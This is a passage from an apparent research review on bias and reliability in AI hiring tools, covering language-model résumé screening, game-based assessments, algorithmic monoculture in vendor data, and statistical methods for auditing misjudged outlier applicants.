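This design magnifies small preferences, because a very slight one can lead a model to choose the same candidate nearly every time when all three are otherwise identical. The results therefore can't show how much the answer would matter among candidates with different qualifications. Employers also usually collect such answers separately from the résumé, so the answers could affect a screening model's choice only if the employer included them in its input.

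A much larger experiment compared the effects of the label and of qualifications. For *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated résumés for 177 American occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender and race and whether the candidate reported a disability. They had 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each make 70,800 choices between two candidates. The candidates differed in their qualifications and often in these labels too, so regression could separate the two effects.

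Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human preferences, as they do with chatbot models. On average, these models chose candidates who reported a disability 6% less often than equally qualified candidates who did not. Given one candidate of each kind, they would choose the disabled one about 48 times in 100. Judging by the regression coefficients, reporting a disability lowered a candidate's chances about as much as having half a year less education, or six to seven weeks less work experience. The effect varied between models, and some favoured disabled candidates. The models also chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones.

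The nine models without this further training had a smaller disability penalty, about 3%. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model family with public training data. The examples mentioned disability less often than race or gender, and less often included arguments for disabled people's equal standing. This might explain why the training raised scores for women and Black candidates but not for disabled candidates. Testing this explanation would require changing the examples and retraining the model.

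Human employers seem to be considerably harsher on disabled applicants than the models are. Wang and colleagues compared their results with a pooled analysis of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. In those experiments, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses, so if 20% of other applicants heard back, about 12% of disabled applicants would. The comparison is rough, because the employers decided whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates. The résumés in Wang and colleagues' experiment also mentioned "a disability" without naming it, and Glazko and colleagues' results suggest that the type could matter. But the gap between 6% and 41% is so wide that an employer who replaced human screeners with one of these models might well reject fewer disabled applicants.

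Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kassir and others of about 400,000 applicants. It found that a vendor's methods for reducing adverse impact in its commercial tool also worked for people who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD.

None of these experiments compared the language models' choices with job performance. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' assumptions about disabled workers are accurate. If supervisors at a firm with inaccessible software give disabled employees lower ratings, a model that marks down disabled applicants might predict those ratings better than one that ignores disability. The employer could still be breaking the law by using that model, and the remedy would be to make the workplace software accessible.

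### Did the label change the score, or the wording?

An experiment that changes only a few lines of a CV may still change more than one thing. Adding a disability award makes the CV longer and draws attention to volunteering and advocacy as well as to disability.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested how gender cues in résumés affect language models' salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same but changing the name, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men.

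The researchers then took 300 of the résumés and varied the names and the descriptive words separately. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the same four playing a senior expert. Words such as "decisive" raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest. A researcher who tested only the complete versions might have attributed the whole gap to gender.

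Wording can harm an applicant as much as a label can. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also found that models react to how a résumé presents a candidate's qualifications, even when the qualifications stay the same. Someone who learned a trade in another country, or who has never had help with a résumé, is more likely to describe ordinary skills in unusual words. That person could score lower without belonging to any group the model treats badly.

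### Gaps, foreign experience and changes of career

*BiasLab* (2026) presented ten language models with the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and with the opposite statement. All ten leaned towards equal performance, DeepSeek V3.2 most weakly and GPT-5.2 most strongly. Most gave consistent answers to both wordings.

However, a model's answer to a general question may not match its decisions. A recruiter can sincerely say that gaps don't matter and still rank the résumé without one first, so a model's stated opinion also needs to be checked against its rankings. It is also unclear whether the opinion is correct. According to *BiasLab*, no known published study had established whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. Until someone does that research, there is little evidence for either the models' optimistic answers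 or the logistics firm's penalty of half a point per year.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a person's work history can matter far more than a label. Some of their fictitious candidates had no work experience, so their résumés also lacked the skill descriptions that other candidates listed under each job. In the regression estimates, having no experience reduced the odds of being chosen by about 97%, on top of the loss for each missing year. The disability penalty was also somewhat larger for candidates without experience, about 11% instead of 7%.

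Much of the first loss is reasonable, since most of the jobs call for experience. But label experiments leave it out, because researchers give the disabled and non-disabled candidates the same history to isolate the label's effect. A disability often affects the history too. An applicant who lost the equivalent of a few weeks' experience to the label could lose the equivalent of years to the consequences of the disability, and a label experiment would measure only the loss from the label.

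The clearest evidence on foreign experience concerns human employers. Keita and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by the economist Philip Oreopoulos, in which experience abroad lowered an applicant's chance of a reply. In their own test of models, the résumés for Arab, Asian and Hispanic candidates mentioned a second language and related affiliations. Ethnic group affected the models' output less consistently than gender did. They point out that any difference could come from the languages and affiliations, some of which an employer might consider relevant to the job. Their experiment did not test foreign credentials, because the candidates' degrees and jobs were the same in every version.

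A change of career is even harder to test this way. Researchers can delete the word "autism" from an award and leave the rest of the CV intact. But if they delete the hospital years from the former nurse's résumé, it will show either a ten-year gap or a much younger programmer. Neither version describes the same candidate without the career change, so researchers have no matched résumé to compare with hers.

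### Can the tools judge a résumé at all?

A tool that gives everyone about the same score will pass a test for unfair discrimination. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) calls this an "illusion of neutrality" and checks for it in the free, mid-2025 versions of eight public AI platforms. Some platforms offered both a fast and a slower version, so the study covered 13 versions.

Webster wrote three fictitious résumés, for a finance director, a human resources (HR) manager and a fraud executive. Each chatbot version rated every résumé for all three jobs, so three of the nine pairings matched. For the fast version of ChatGPT, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ratings. For the HR job, ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The fast version of Grok gave the same three résumés 92, 92 and 89, respectively, and across all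 nine pairings the match explained none of the variation. Grok had shown little sign of racial or gender bias in Webster's other tests, but its ratings also hardly depended on the candidate's experience.

A second test used two résumés from people who had worked only in the service industry, both applying for the finance job. One was well written, and the other was full of finance terms used nonsensically, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated both poorly. Grok gave the well-written résumé 15 out of 100 and the nonsensical one 92. The slower version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, gave them 10 and 89.5. Grok could evidently tell some résumés apart, but it was relying on vocabulary. An able applicant who describes relevant work without the usual terms would do badly with such a tool.

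Repeated ratings also varied more for some candidates than for others. Gemini's slower version varied most on the fraud résumé, where the standard deviation was 29.5% of the average rating. The candidate, a bank's call-centre manager with a degree in graphic design, was applying for a senior vice president job. This candidate was meant to be weak, and a low average makes such a percentage larger. But an applicant with that background could pass or fail depending on which rating the employer got.

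Webster's tests show that some tools are plainly unfit, so showing no bias is not enough reason to choose a tool. Newer models have replaced the ones tested. The tests' standard of competence could work against unusual applicants, because Webster counted a low score as correct whenever a résumé came from a different field than the job. A tool therefore does well if it marks down a finance manager who applies for an HR job, and it might do the same to a nurse who applies to be a programmer. Three recruiters had confirmed that the résumés were strong, moderate and weak fits for their intended jobs, but nobody had measured how well people performed after moving between the fields.

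Castleman and colleagues avoid that problem by building résumé pairs in which one candidate has every qualification of the other and more. When they replaced their computer-written software engineering résumés with less uniform ones based on real résumés posted on Reddit, models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% to 92%, and the weaker Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 90%.

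Most of the additional errors were abstentions, in which a model chose neither candidate although one was better. An abstention is less harmful than picking the worse candidate if a recruiter then reads both résumés. But if the employer's software ranks the two as equal, the better candidate gets no credit for the extra qualification.

### Games and tests

Many employers also use short computer games that measure reaction time, attention or reasoning. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021) compared autistic job seekers with a general sample on games that measure cognitive ability. The two groups performed similarly overall, with a few differences. This is good evidence against the assumption that such games must put autistic people at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that the scores predict job performance equally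 well for autistic people, which would have required a measure of job performance. Similar averages could also hide very misleading scores for a few autistic people.

People with a wider range of disabilities had a much worse experience in *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation. The 17 participants each took up to eight simulated hiring tests and then discussed them in interviews. Eleven were seeking or likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. The tests included games, a personality test, questions about situations at work and a video interview with automatic analysis of facial expressions.

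Nine of the 17 could not finish at least one test because of their disability, and seven others scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. By definition, one test taker in twenty scores below the fifth percentile, so an ordinary person who took eight unrelated tests would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once, which makes the second figure less striking.

The results of one arithmetic game are much harder to attribute to chance. Players had to click on equations that appeared in different parts of the screen. Seven participants couldn't finish, and nine of the ten who finished scored below the fifth percentile. Only two of the seven participants with vision disabilities finished, and they scored in the first and third percentiles. Luria and colleagues had no comparison group of their own, and the scores came from test-preparation websites. Other users of those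 sites may have practised, but that is unlikely to explain results this poor across nearly the whole group.

In interviews, most of the blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One blind participant got through a game about inflating a balloon by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, a technique many screen-reader users would not know. Participants with cognitive disabilities described crowded screens and irrelevant details. A deaf participant whose first language was American Sign Language wanted the instructions in that language. One website offered 25% more time, and the other offered no specific accommodations.

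*Screened Out* did not compare scores with job performance, but the clearest cases hardly require that comparison. If a screen reader can't read an equation aloud, a blind applicant's failure to solve it is no evidence about her arithmetic. One participant with a brain injury, who scored in the fourth percentile on a game, described taking depositions and arguing motions in court. This is one person's account of their own work, but it suggests that the score measured something other than the ability to do that job.

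On the test about workplace situations, four of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities either didn't finish or scored below the tenth percentile, but two others scored in the 67th and 72nd percentiles.

The face analysis is harder to interpret. Among the 14 people who completed the video interview, the software labelled 40% of the expressions "neutral", 18% "angry" and 17% "surprise". It detected happiness in only one person, in two of nine answers, and labelled the other seven "disgust". One participant had a facial disfigurement from a gunshot and could not really smile or frown, so the labels could hardly have been meaningful for them. For the others, the percentages would indicate a disadvantage only if non-disabled people got different ones, and the study included no such comparison.

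### When a model chose people whom recruiters overlooked

The strongest evidence that a model can help people with unusual backgrounds comes from an experiment in Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, at a company hiring for white-collar technical jobs. A model learned from the company's past applicants which kinds of people did well in interviews. New applicants whom the model rated highly enough were randomly assigned either to an automatic interview or to the company's usual human screeners, who decided whether to interview them. The interviewers did not know whether the model or the screeners had selected an applicant.

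Candidates the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mainly from non-traditional candidates, whom the human screeners had been undervaluing. These included people without a degree from an elite college, a referral, previous experience or the usual credentials.

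A model could learn this even from biased people's decisions. Suppose recruiters interviewed 400 of 1,000 applicants from elite colleges, of whom 120 received offers, and 40 of 1,000 applicants from other colleges, of whom 20 received offers. A model trained to predict who gets an interview would reproduce the recruiters' preference for elite colleges, but one trained to predict who gets an offer after an interview would learn that the success rate was 30% for interviewees from elite colleges and 50% for the others.

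The 50% might be misleading if the recruiters chose those 40 because they were exceptional. It is much more informative if the recruiters were inconsistent and let in some ordinary applicants by chance. Such inconsistency is the central condition in Cowgill's theory, which holds that a model can correct a human bias only if past decisions were noisy enough to let some undervalued people through. Rejecting all 1,000 would produce the kind of censoring that Chien and colleagues simulated.

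This condition limits what the experiment implies about outliers. Non-traditional candidates were uncommon among the company's past interviewees, but the model had enough of them to learn how they did. The logistics firm's records contain no such cases for people with long gaps. The experiment also compared only applicants whom the model rated highly, so Cowgill's results can't show how many excellent applicants it rated poorly.

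*Hiring as Exploration*, a later comparison at another large company, shows that the choice of model matters too. An ordinary model trained on past results selected people who were more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's recruiters, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants for whom its predictions were uncertain, also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate and selected a more diverse group than they had. The study judged selections by whether the company eventually hired the person, which is a weaker criterion than job performance because it is affected by the company's own preferences. Still, the two models could give opposite results for an applicant unlike most of those in the records, because the first has little evidence in her favor and the second gives her extra credit for that lack of evidence.

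## Does a shared vendor reject the same people everywhere?

If the logistics firm misjudges the woman with the three-year gap, she can apply elsewhere, and another employer may judge her better. Her chances are worse if the other employers buy their screening models from the same vendor. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used HireVue's algorithms. It is the first study to follow real applicants from employer to employer through one vendor's models.

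### The argument about arbitrary exclusion

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman set out the moral argument against monoculture in 2022. Suppose one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman argue that this is foolish but doesn't wrong the other applicants, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race is a different matter.)

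A model can pick up an equally arbitrary rule from an accident in its training data. For example, if the only two graduates of a small college in the staff file both did badly, the model may learn to reject that college's graduates. If every employer in a field uses that model, those graduates lose access to the whole field. Creel and Hellman consider exclusion on this scale a harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. They add that even a rule that serves employers well may not be justified if it shuts people out of enough opportunities.

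The argument applies to an unusual applicant even if she belongs to no protected group. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which all companies use one system with the same criteria and each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that employers tend toward sharing a system because few can afford to build their own.

### Games, features and fifty employees

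Bommasani and colleagues obtained their data from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with short online games. (Harver now owns it, as General (2026) reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*.) Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Software extracts features from their play, and a model uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 are labeled "recommend". At the average position, 58% of applicants get this label. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all.

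For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role, whom the client chooses, from random profiles in pymetrics's database. Applicants therefore score higher for resembling the chosen employees in whatever ways those employees differ from the random profiles. If the employees react quickly because the firm has always hired young graduates, applicants with quick reactions will score higher whether or not the job requires them.

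Fifty employees also provide little evidence about unusual people. Suppose one person in 200 plays the games in some rare way, and the rate is the same among the firm's good employees. Then 78% of random samples of 50 good employees will include nobody who plays that way, and a flexible model trained on such a sample could learn to treat that way of playing as a sign that someone is unlike the firm's good employees.

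The data cover December 2018 to December 2022, when 3,372,132 people sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

### Adverse impact, pooled and by position

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

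Analysing each position separately gives different results. Among positions with enough applicants who reported their race, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, with an impact ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

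Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide a racial disparity in one of them. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for a warehouse job and a finance job. The models recommend 60% of White applicants for each job, but 72% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 42% for the finance job. The pooled rates are 57% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.95, although the ratio for the finance job is 0.70.

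The method probably overcounts adverse impact a little, because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and that group will have done well partly by luck. But luck explains little of the 10.6%, because it would also affect the result for Hispanic applicants, who sent nearly as many applications as Black applicants, and only 0.8% of positions had adverse impact against them.

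The vendor's own earlier study of about 400,000 applicants was more reassuring. The impact ratio for Black candidates compared with White ones averaged 0.93 across 60 jobs. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they were normally distributed, about a tenth of the jobs would have had a ratio below 0.8, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues found. The company tries to remove adverse impact from each model before using it, but it can test a model only on people whose data it already has, and later applicants may differ from them.

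### Rejection by every position

Systemic rejection means that every position a person applies to rejects them. Some people will have this experience by bad luck alone, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many there would be if positions made their decisions independently. For an applicant to k positions,

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each s is the share of applicants that a position recommends. With three positions that recommend 50%, 60% and 70%, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If the three models ranked everyone identically, anyone who failed the most lenient one would fail the others too, and the figure would be 30%.

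For every number of applications, more people got no recommendation than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got none, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, independent decisions would produce about 3% and 0.02%. These two estimates are rough because some positions are stricter than others. However, about 84% of people applied only once, and the 4% is about 21 of the 522 people who applied to ten positions.

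Some of the agreement arises because companies use the same model or the same game results. At least 42 models served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model could receive the same score twice, but this rarely happened. Much more often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. If someone plays during a migraine, or with a screen reader that garbles the instructions, those results count toward every application they make to pymetrics clients in that period.

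### Agreement without a shared fault

A rate above the baseline does not prove that the models share a fault, because accurate models would also agree. Suppose half of all applicants suit most jobs, and each model recommends 80% of that half and 36% of the other. Suppose also that the models' decisions are independent within each half. The overall recommendation rate is then 58%, as in the data, but 8.5% of people who apply to four positions get no recommendation, rather than the 3% that the baseline predicts. Real differences between applicants could therefore account for much of the observed 10%. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this limits how their result can be interpreted.

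Bommasani and colleagues tried to address the problem with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The baseline's predictions were close to the actual results in that experiment. For example, 1.9% of fictitious applicants with 15 applications heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 1.6%. Bommasani's team suggests that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to centralised assessment.

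This comparison is weaker than it looks. The economists designed their fictitious applicants' résumés to be equally appealing, so we would expect independent results even from employers with identical tastes. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat different résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details. A fairer test would follow real people whose applications go to several unrelated vendors.

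### Would applying more widely help?

People choose where to apply, and those who find a job stop applying, which could distort the observed rates. To avoid this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them.

Nobody failed everywhere, but the person with the fewest recommendations got only 52, from 11% of the models. If each model had independently recommended 58% of applicants, the lowest total among the 939 would have been about 250. If ten models were picked at random, the person with 52 would have about a one-in-three chance of failing all of them. With 25 models, the chance would be 6%. Some of the 52 recommendations may be for jobs in another country or for work that person can't do.

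A more realistic version of the simulation limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to, which left an average of about 145 models per person. People then needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The figure of 25 is imprecise, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that recruiters consider, so getting an interview would take more applications.

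### Were the rejected people unusual?

Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the people rejected everywhere played unusually. Their data included the features of each person's play, so a researcher with the same access could measure how far each applicant's play lies from that of most people in the database, giving more weight to features that strongly affect the scores. Every model would then score everyone, so that which jobs people applied for couldn't affect the result.

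The comparison needs a sample much larger than 939 people, because only nine of them would be in the most unusual 1%. If 4% of ordinary people and 8% of the most unusual 1% fail ten randomly chosen models, a researcher would need about 230 unusual people, and so a sample of about 23,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Unusual people might also be overrepresented among those whom nearly every model recommends, since a rare feature can raise or lower a score.

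Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the models had misjudged anyone. Showing that would take a measure of ability independent of the games, such as a work sample or job trials for some of the rejected applicants. Having people replay the games would show how much of the models' agreement comes from a single bad session. Any such study would need a vendor's cooperation, because the researchers' access ended in December 2025 and their contract required them to delete the data.

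### Does sharing a model make exclusion worse?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument from exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the favourite at the next once the top candidate is hired. A person whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if the firms rank separately and each has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screening model is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

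This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment. It is less convincing about unusual applicants, because Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model may leave *different* people jobless. Suppose a qualified applicant's scores are so noisy that she has a 30% chance of passing any one model. If ten employers use models with independent errors, she has a 97% chance of passing at least one, but if they share a model and her stored results, her chance stays at 30%. Any job she gets is one somebody else doesn't, so the benefit of using independent models depends on whether she would do the job better. Passing the screen also matters more for her than for most people, because a recruiter who reads her application might notice what the model missed.

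Using different models helps only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. The rate was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from the same company. As with pymetrics, some of the agreement between models may reflect real differences between applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion. It contrasts this with human hiring, where discrimination against Black applicants varies greatly between employers.

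Sharing a model can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that take turns to hire, each using either its own ranking of applicants or a more accurate shared one. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise the result, each firm may do best by choosing the shared ranking, yet the people hired can be worse on average than if every firm had used its own. Separate rankings bring more information into the market. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a vendor could average many models into one, which did slightly better in their simulations than keeping the models separate. But averaging wouldn't correct an error that all the models make about the same person.

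Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a monoculture explores too little. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression and every firm relies on the same record of it, no firm has a reason to try her. If firms have separate records, one may have seen her on a better day, and it may hire her and learn how good she is. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm saw how each hire turned out. Firms that started with separate information chose better workers overall than firms that all started with the same limited information. Firms that pooled all their separate information at the start did better still.

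## How should an audit look for misjudged outliers?

An employer or outside auditor can check whether a model misjudges unusual applicants by combining methods from psychometrics and computer science in five steps.

1. Choose the criterion, such as supervisors' ratings after a year, before looking at any results.
2. Give every applicant, including the rejected ones, a score for how unusual their data are, for example their distance from the training data.
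3. Divide the applicants by that score, and compare the divisions' average errors, spread of errors, calibration and rejection rates.
4. Test named groups with Cleary's regression and DIF methods.
5. Review individual cases, starting with unusual applicants whom the model rejected.

Established practice in selection testing includes choosing a criterion and testing named groups, but not dividing people by unusualness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided images and text this way. Doing the same with job applicants, and using unusualness to pick cases for review, is a proposal that no American law or professional standard requires.

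The unusualness score must not depend on the outcome. If the auditor called people unusual because their performance was far from the prediction, the most unusual people would have the largest errors by definition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also recommend looking at the model's confidence. When a typical applicant scores close to 0.50, similar people in the records probably had mixed results, and the uncertainty is real. But the model may have reached a score of 0.95 for an unusual applicant by extrapolating.

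The choice of named groups should depend on the tool. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that a method designed for one kind of discrimination needs a new justification before it is applied to another, and that attention to context keeps the number of groups manageable. An auditor might start with people who stutter when testing an automated interview, and with people returning from long illness when testing a résumé model.

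### How many people it takes

Suppose the model underpredicts the performance of the most unusual 1% of applicants by 0.3 SD on average. The number of people with known outcomes needed to detect this is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD of errors / average error)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error. If the errors have an SD of 1, n is 88. A firm that hires a tenth of its applicants needs 880 unusual applicants to get 88 unusual employees, and about 88,000 applicants in all.

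Even that may not be enough, because the model may pass fewer of the unusual applicants. In the invented results below, 88,000 people apply, and recruiters hire about 17% of those who pass the screen in each division. Errors are actual minus predicted performance, so a positive average means the model predicted too low.

| Division | Applicants | Passed the screen | Hired and rated | Average error | SD of errors |
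|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical 90% | 79,200 | 58% | 7,920 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Next 9% | 7,920 | 52% | 710 | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| Most unusual 1% | 880 | 35% | 53 | +0.30 | 1.30 |

The difference in pass rates is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since unusual applicants might suit the job less well. The average error of +0.30 would be evidence that the model is wrong, but with 53 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.65, which includes zero. The wider spread of errors is statistically significant. Differences in spread are easier to detect than differences in averages. If errors are normally distributed, about 25 people give an 80% chance of detecting an SD 1.5 times the usual one. A wide spread could mean that the model predicts too low for some unusual people and too high for others, or that supervisors rate unusual people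 less consistently.

Checking calibration requires even more data. If the auditor sorted the 53 employees into ten bands by score, each band would hold about five people, so the data can support two or three bands at most.

The employees may also differ from the applicant pool. If recruiters hire unusual people only after an outstanding interview, those hired will tend to perform better than the model predicted, even if its scores were accurate for unusual applicants in general.

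### Getting more outcomes

Few employers have 88,000 applicants for comparable jobs, but a large vendor may. The pymetrics data covered almost 3.4 million people, so the most unusual 1% would number about 34,000. Those data did not include performance ratings, which the vendor's clients would have to share. The auditor would also have to measure unusualness separately for each model, because a career that is rare in one firm's records may be common in another's.

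Bayesian partial pooling is a compromise between using one firm's data and merging everyone's. It uses the same formula as the method that ETS considered for small DIF samples. Suppose a firm has 12 highly unusual employees with an average error of +0.50 and a standard error of 0.29. At other firms, the true average error for such employees is about +0.10, with an SD of 0.15 between firms. The firm's own result then gets a weight of

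0.15² / (0.15² + 0.29²) = 0.21

and the combined estimate is 0.21 × 0.50 + 0.79 × 0.10, or about +0.18. Its standard error is only 0.13, but nearly four-fifths of the weight comes from other firms. If this firm's model really is much worse than theirs, partial pooling will hide most of the difference. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian estimates for small groups may be more accurate than raw ones, but prefers confidence intervals for statistical and ethical evaluation.

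The most direct remedy is to collect outcomes for rejected applicants. A firm could pay some of them to complete a work sample, such as planning a day's deliveries. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) covers a similar case, where an auditor has predictions for many cases but can check the true outcomes for only a random sample. It assumes the sample includes enough people from each group. A random 1,000 of the 88,000 applicants would include only about ten from the most unusual 1%, so the firm should draw a separate random sample from each division.

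The firm would need about 175 people from each division to detect a difference of 0.3 SD between unusual and typical applicants with similar scores. That requires about 17,500 applicants rather than 88,000, if everyone invited takes part. But work samples predict job performance only moderately well. A test that a blind applicant's screen reader can't handle would also repeat the original fault.

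### Searching for groups nobody named

The most unusual 1% of people may have little in common, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods that search for badly served groups without anyone having to specify them in advance.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the best known approach, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for every group in a large collection, within a chosen tolerance. The groups can overlap, so one might be everyone over fifty, another everyone with a long career gap, and a third everyone with both. An algorithm looks for a group whose outcomes differ from its scores, corrects those scores, and repeats the search until it finds no such group. In the earlier example, 20 people with long gaps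 scored 0.30, although 14 of them did well. The algorithm would raise their scores to about 0.70.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask how to tell whether a group was underrated or just lucky. Suppose a model gives 20 people a score of 0.30, meaning a 30% chance of success, and 14 succeed. If the scores were accurate, 14 or more would succeed about once in 3,800 tries. That is strong evidence that the model underrated the group, provided the auditor chose the group in advance. But an auditor with ten yes-or-no features can form 960 groups by combining three features at a time. If each group had 20 members with scores of 0.30, the chance that at least one would have 14 or more successes by luck could be as high as one in four. At the usual 5% significance level, testing all 960 would produce 48 false findings on average, even if every score were accurate.

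A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. To detect an underprediction of 0.3 SD, the auditor would then need about 266 people in the group instead of 88. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer a less strict method, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged falsely instead of trying to avoid every false flag. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 people and 58 combinations of race, sex and age, with the limit set at 10%.

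Cherian and Candès use a stricter method to certify that a model works adequately for a group, because they consider a false assurance worse than a false alarm. Their margins of error for small groups were at first too wide to be useful, so they narrowed them for groups above a chosen size, which was 1% of the data in one example. Below that size, halving a group makes its margin four times wider.

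Another protection is to search for groups in one set of data and test them on another. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, do this with health data. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome, and group cases that the trees often sort together. They then measure the audited model's errors in each group on separate cases. In artificial data based on an American care-management programme, their audit detected no overall error, but found that the score predicted too little illness for the sickest patients and too much for the others.

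This method can also distinguish two kinds of racial gap. The score was too low for the sickest patients regardless of race, and Black patients were more common among them. But there was also a gap between Black and White patients who were similarly sick. In hiring, the first pattern would call for better predictions for everyone with a certain kind of history, and the second would call for investigating why the predictions for similar people have different errors.

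The method is of limited use for outliers because Modenesi and colleagues test only groups with at least 100 cases in the audit data and leave out any case that resembles none of the groups. The method also does worse when the error depends on a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. If long gaps make no difference to performance but the model penalises them anyway, the forest is unlikely to group people by their gaps, and the auditor could miss the fault.

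Other search methods also set a minimum group size. Multicalibration covers only groups that make up at least a chosen share of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' first, rough upper bound on the number of cases needed grows a millionfold when that share falls from 1% to 0.1%, although a more careful analysis lowers the bound. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which lets auditors choose new tests as results come in, also sets a minimum share. Without a minimum, the auditor would have to treat the former nurse as a group of one.

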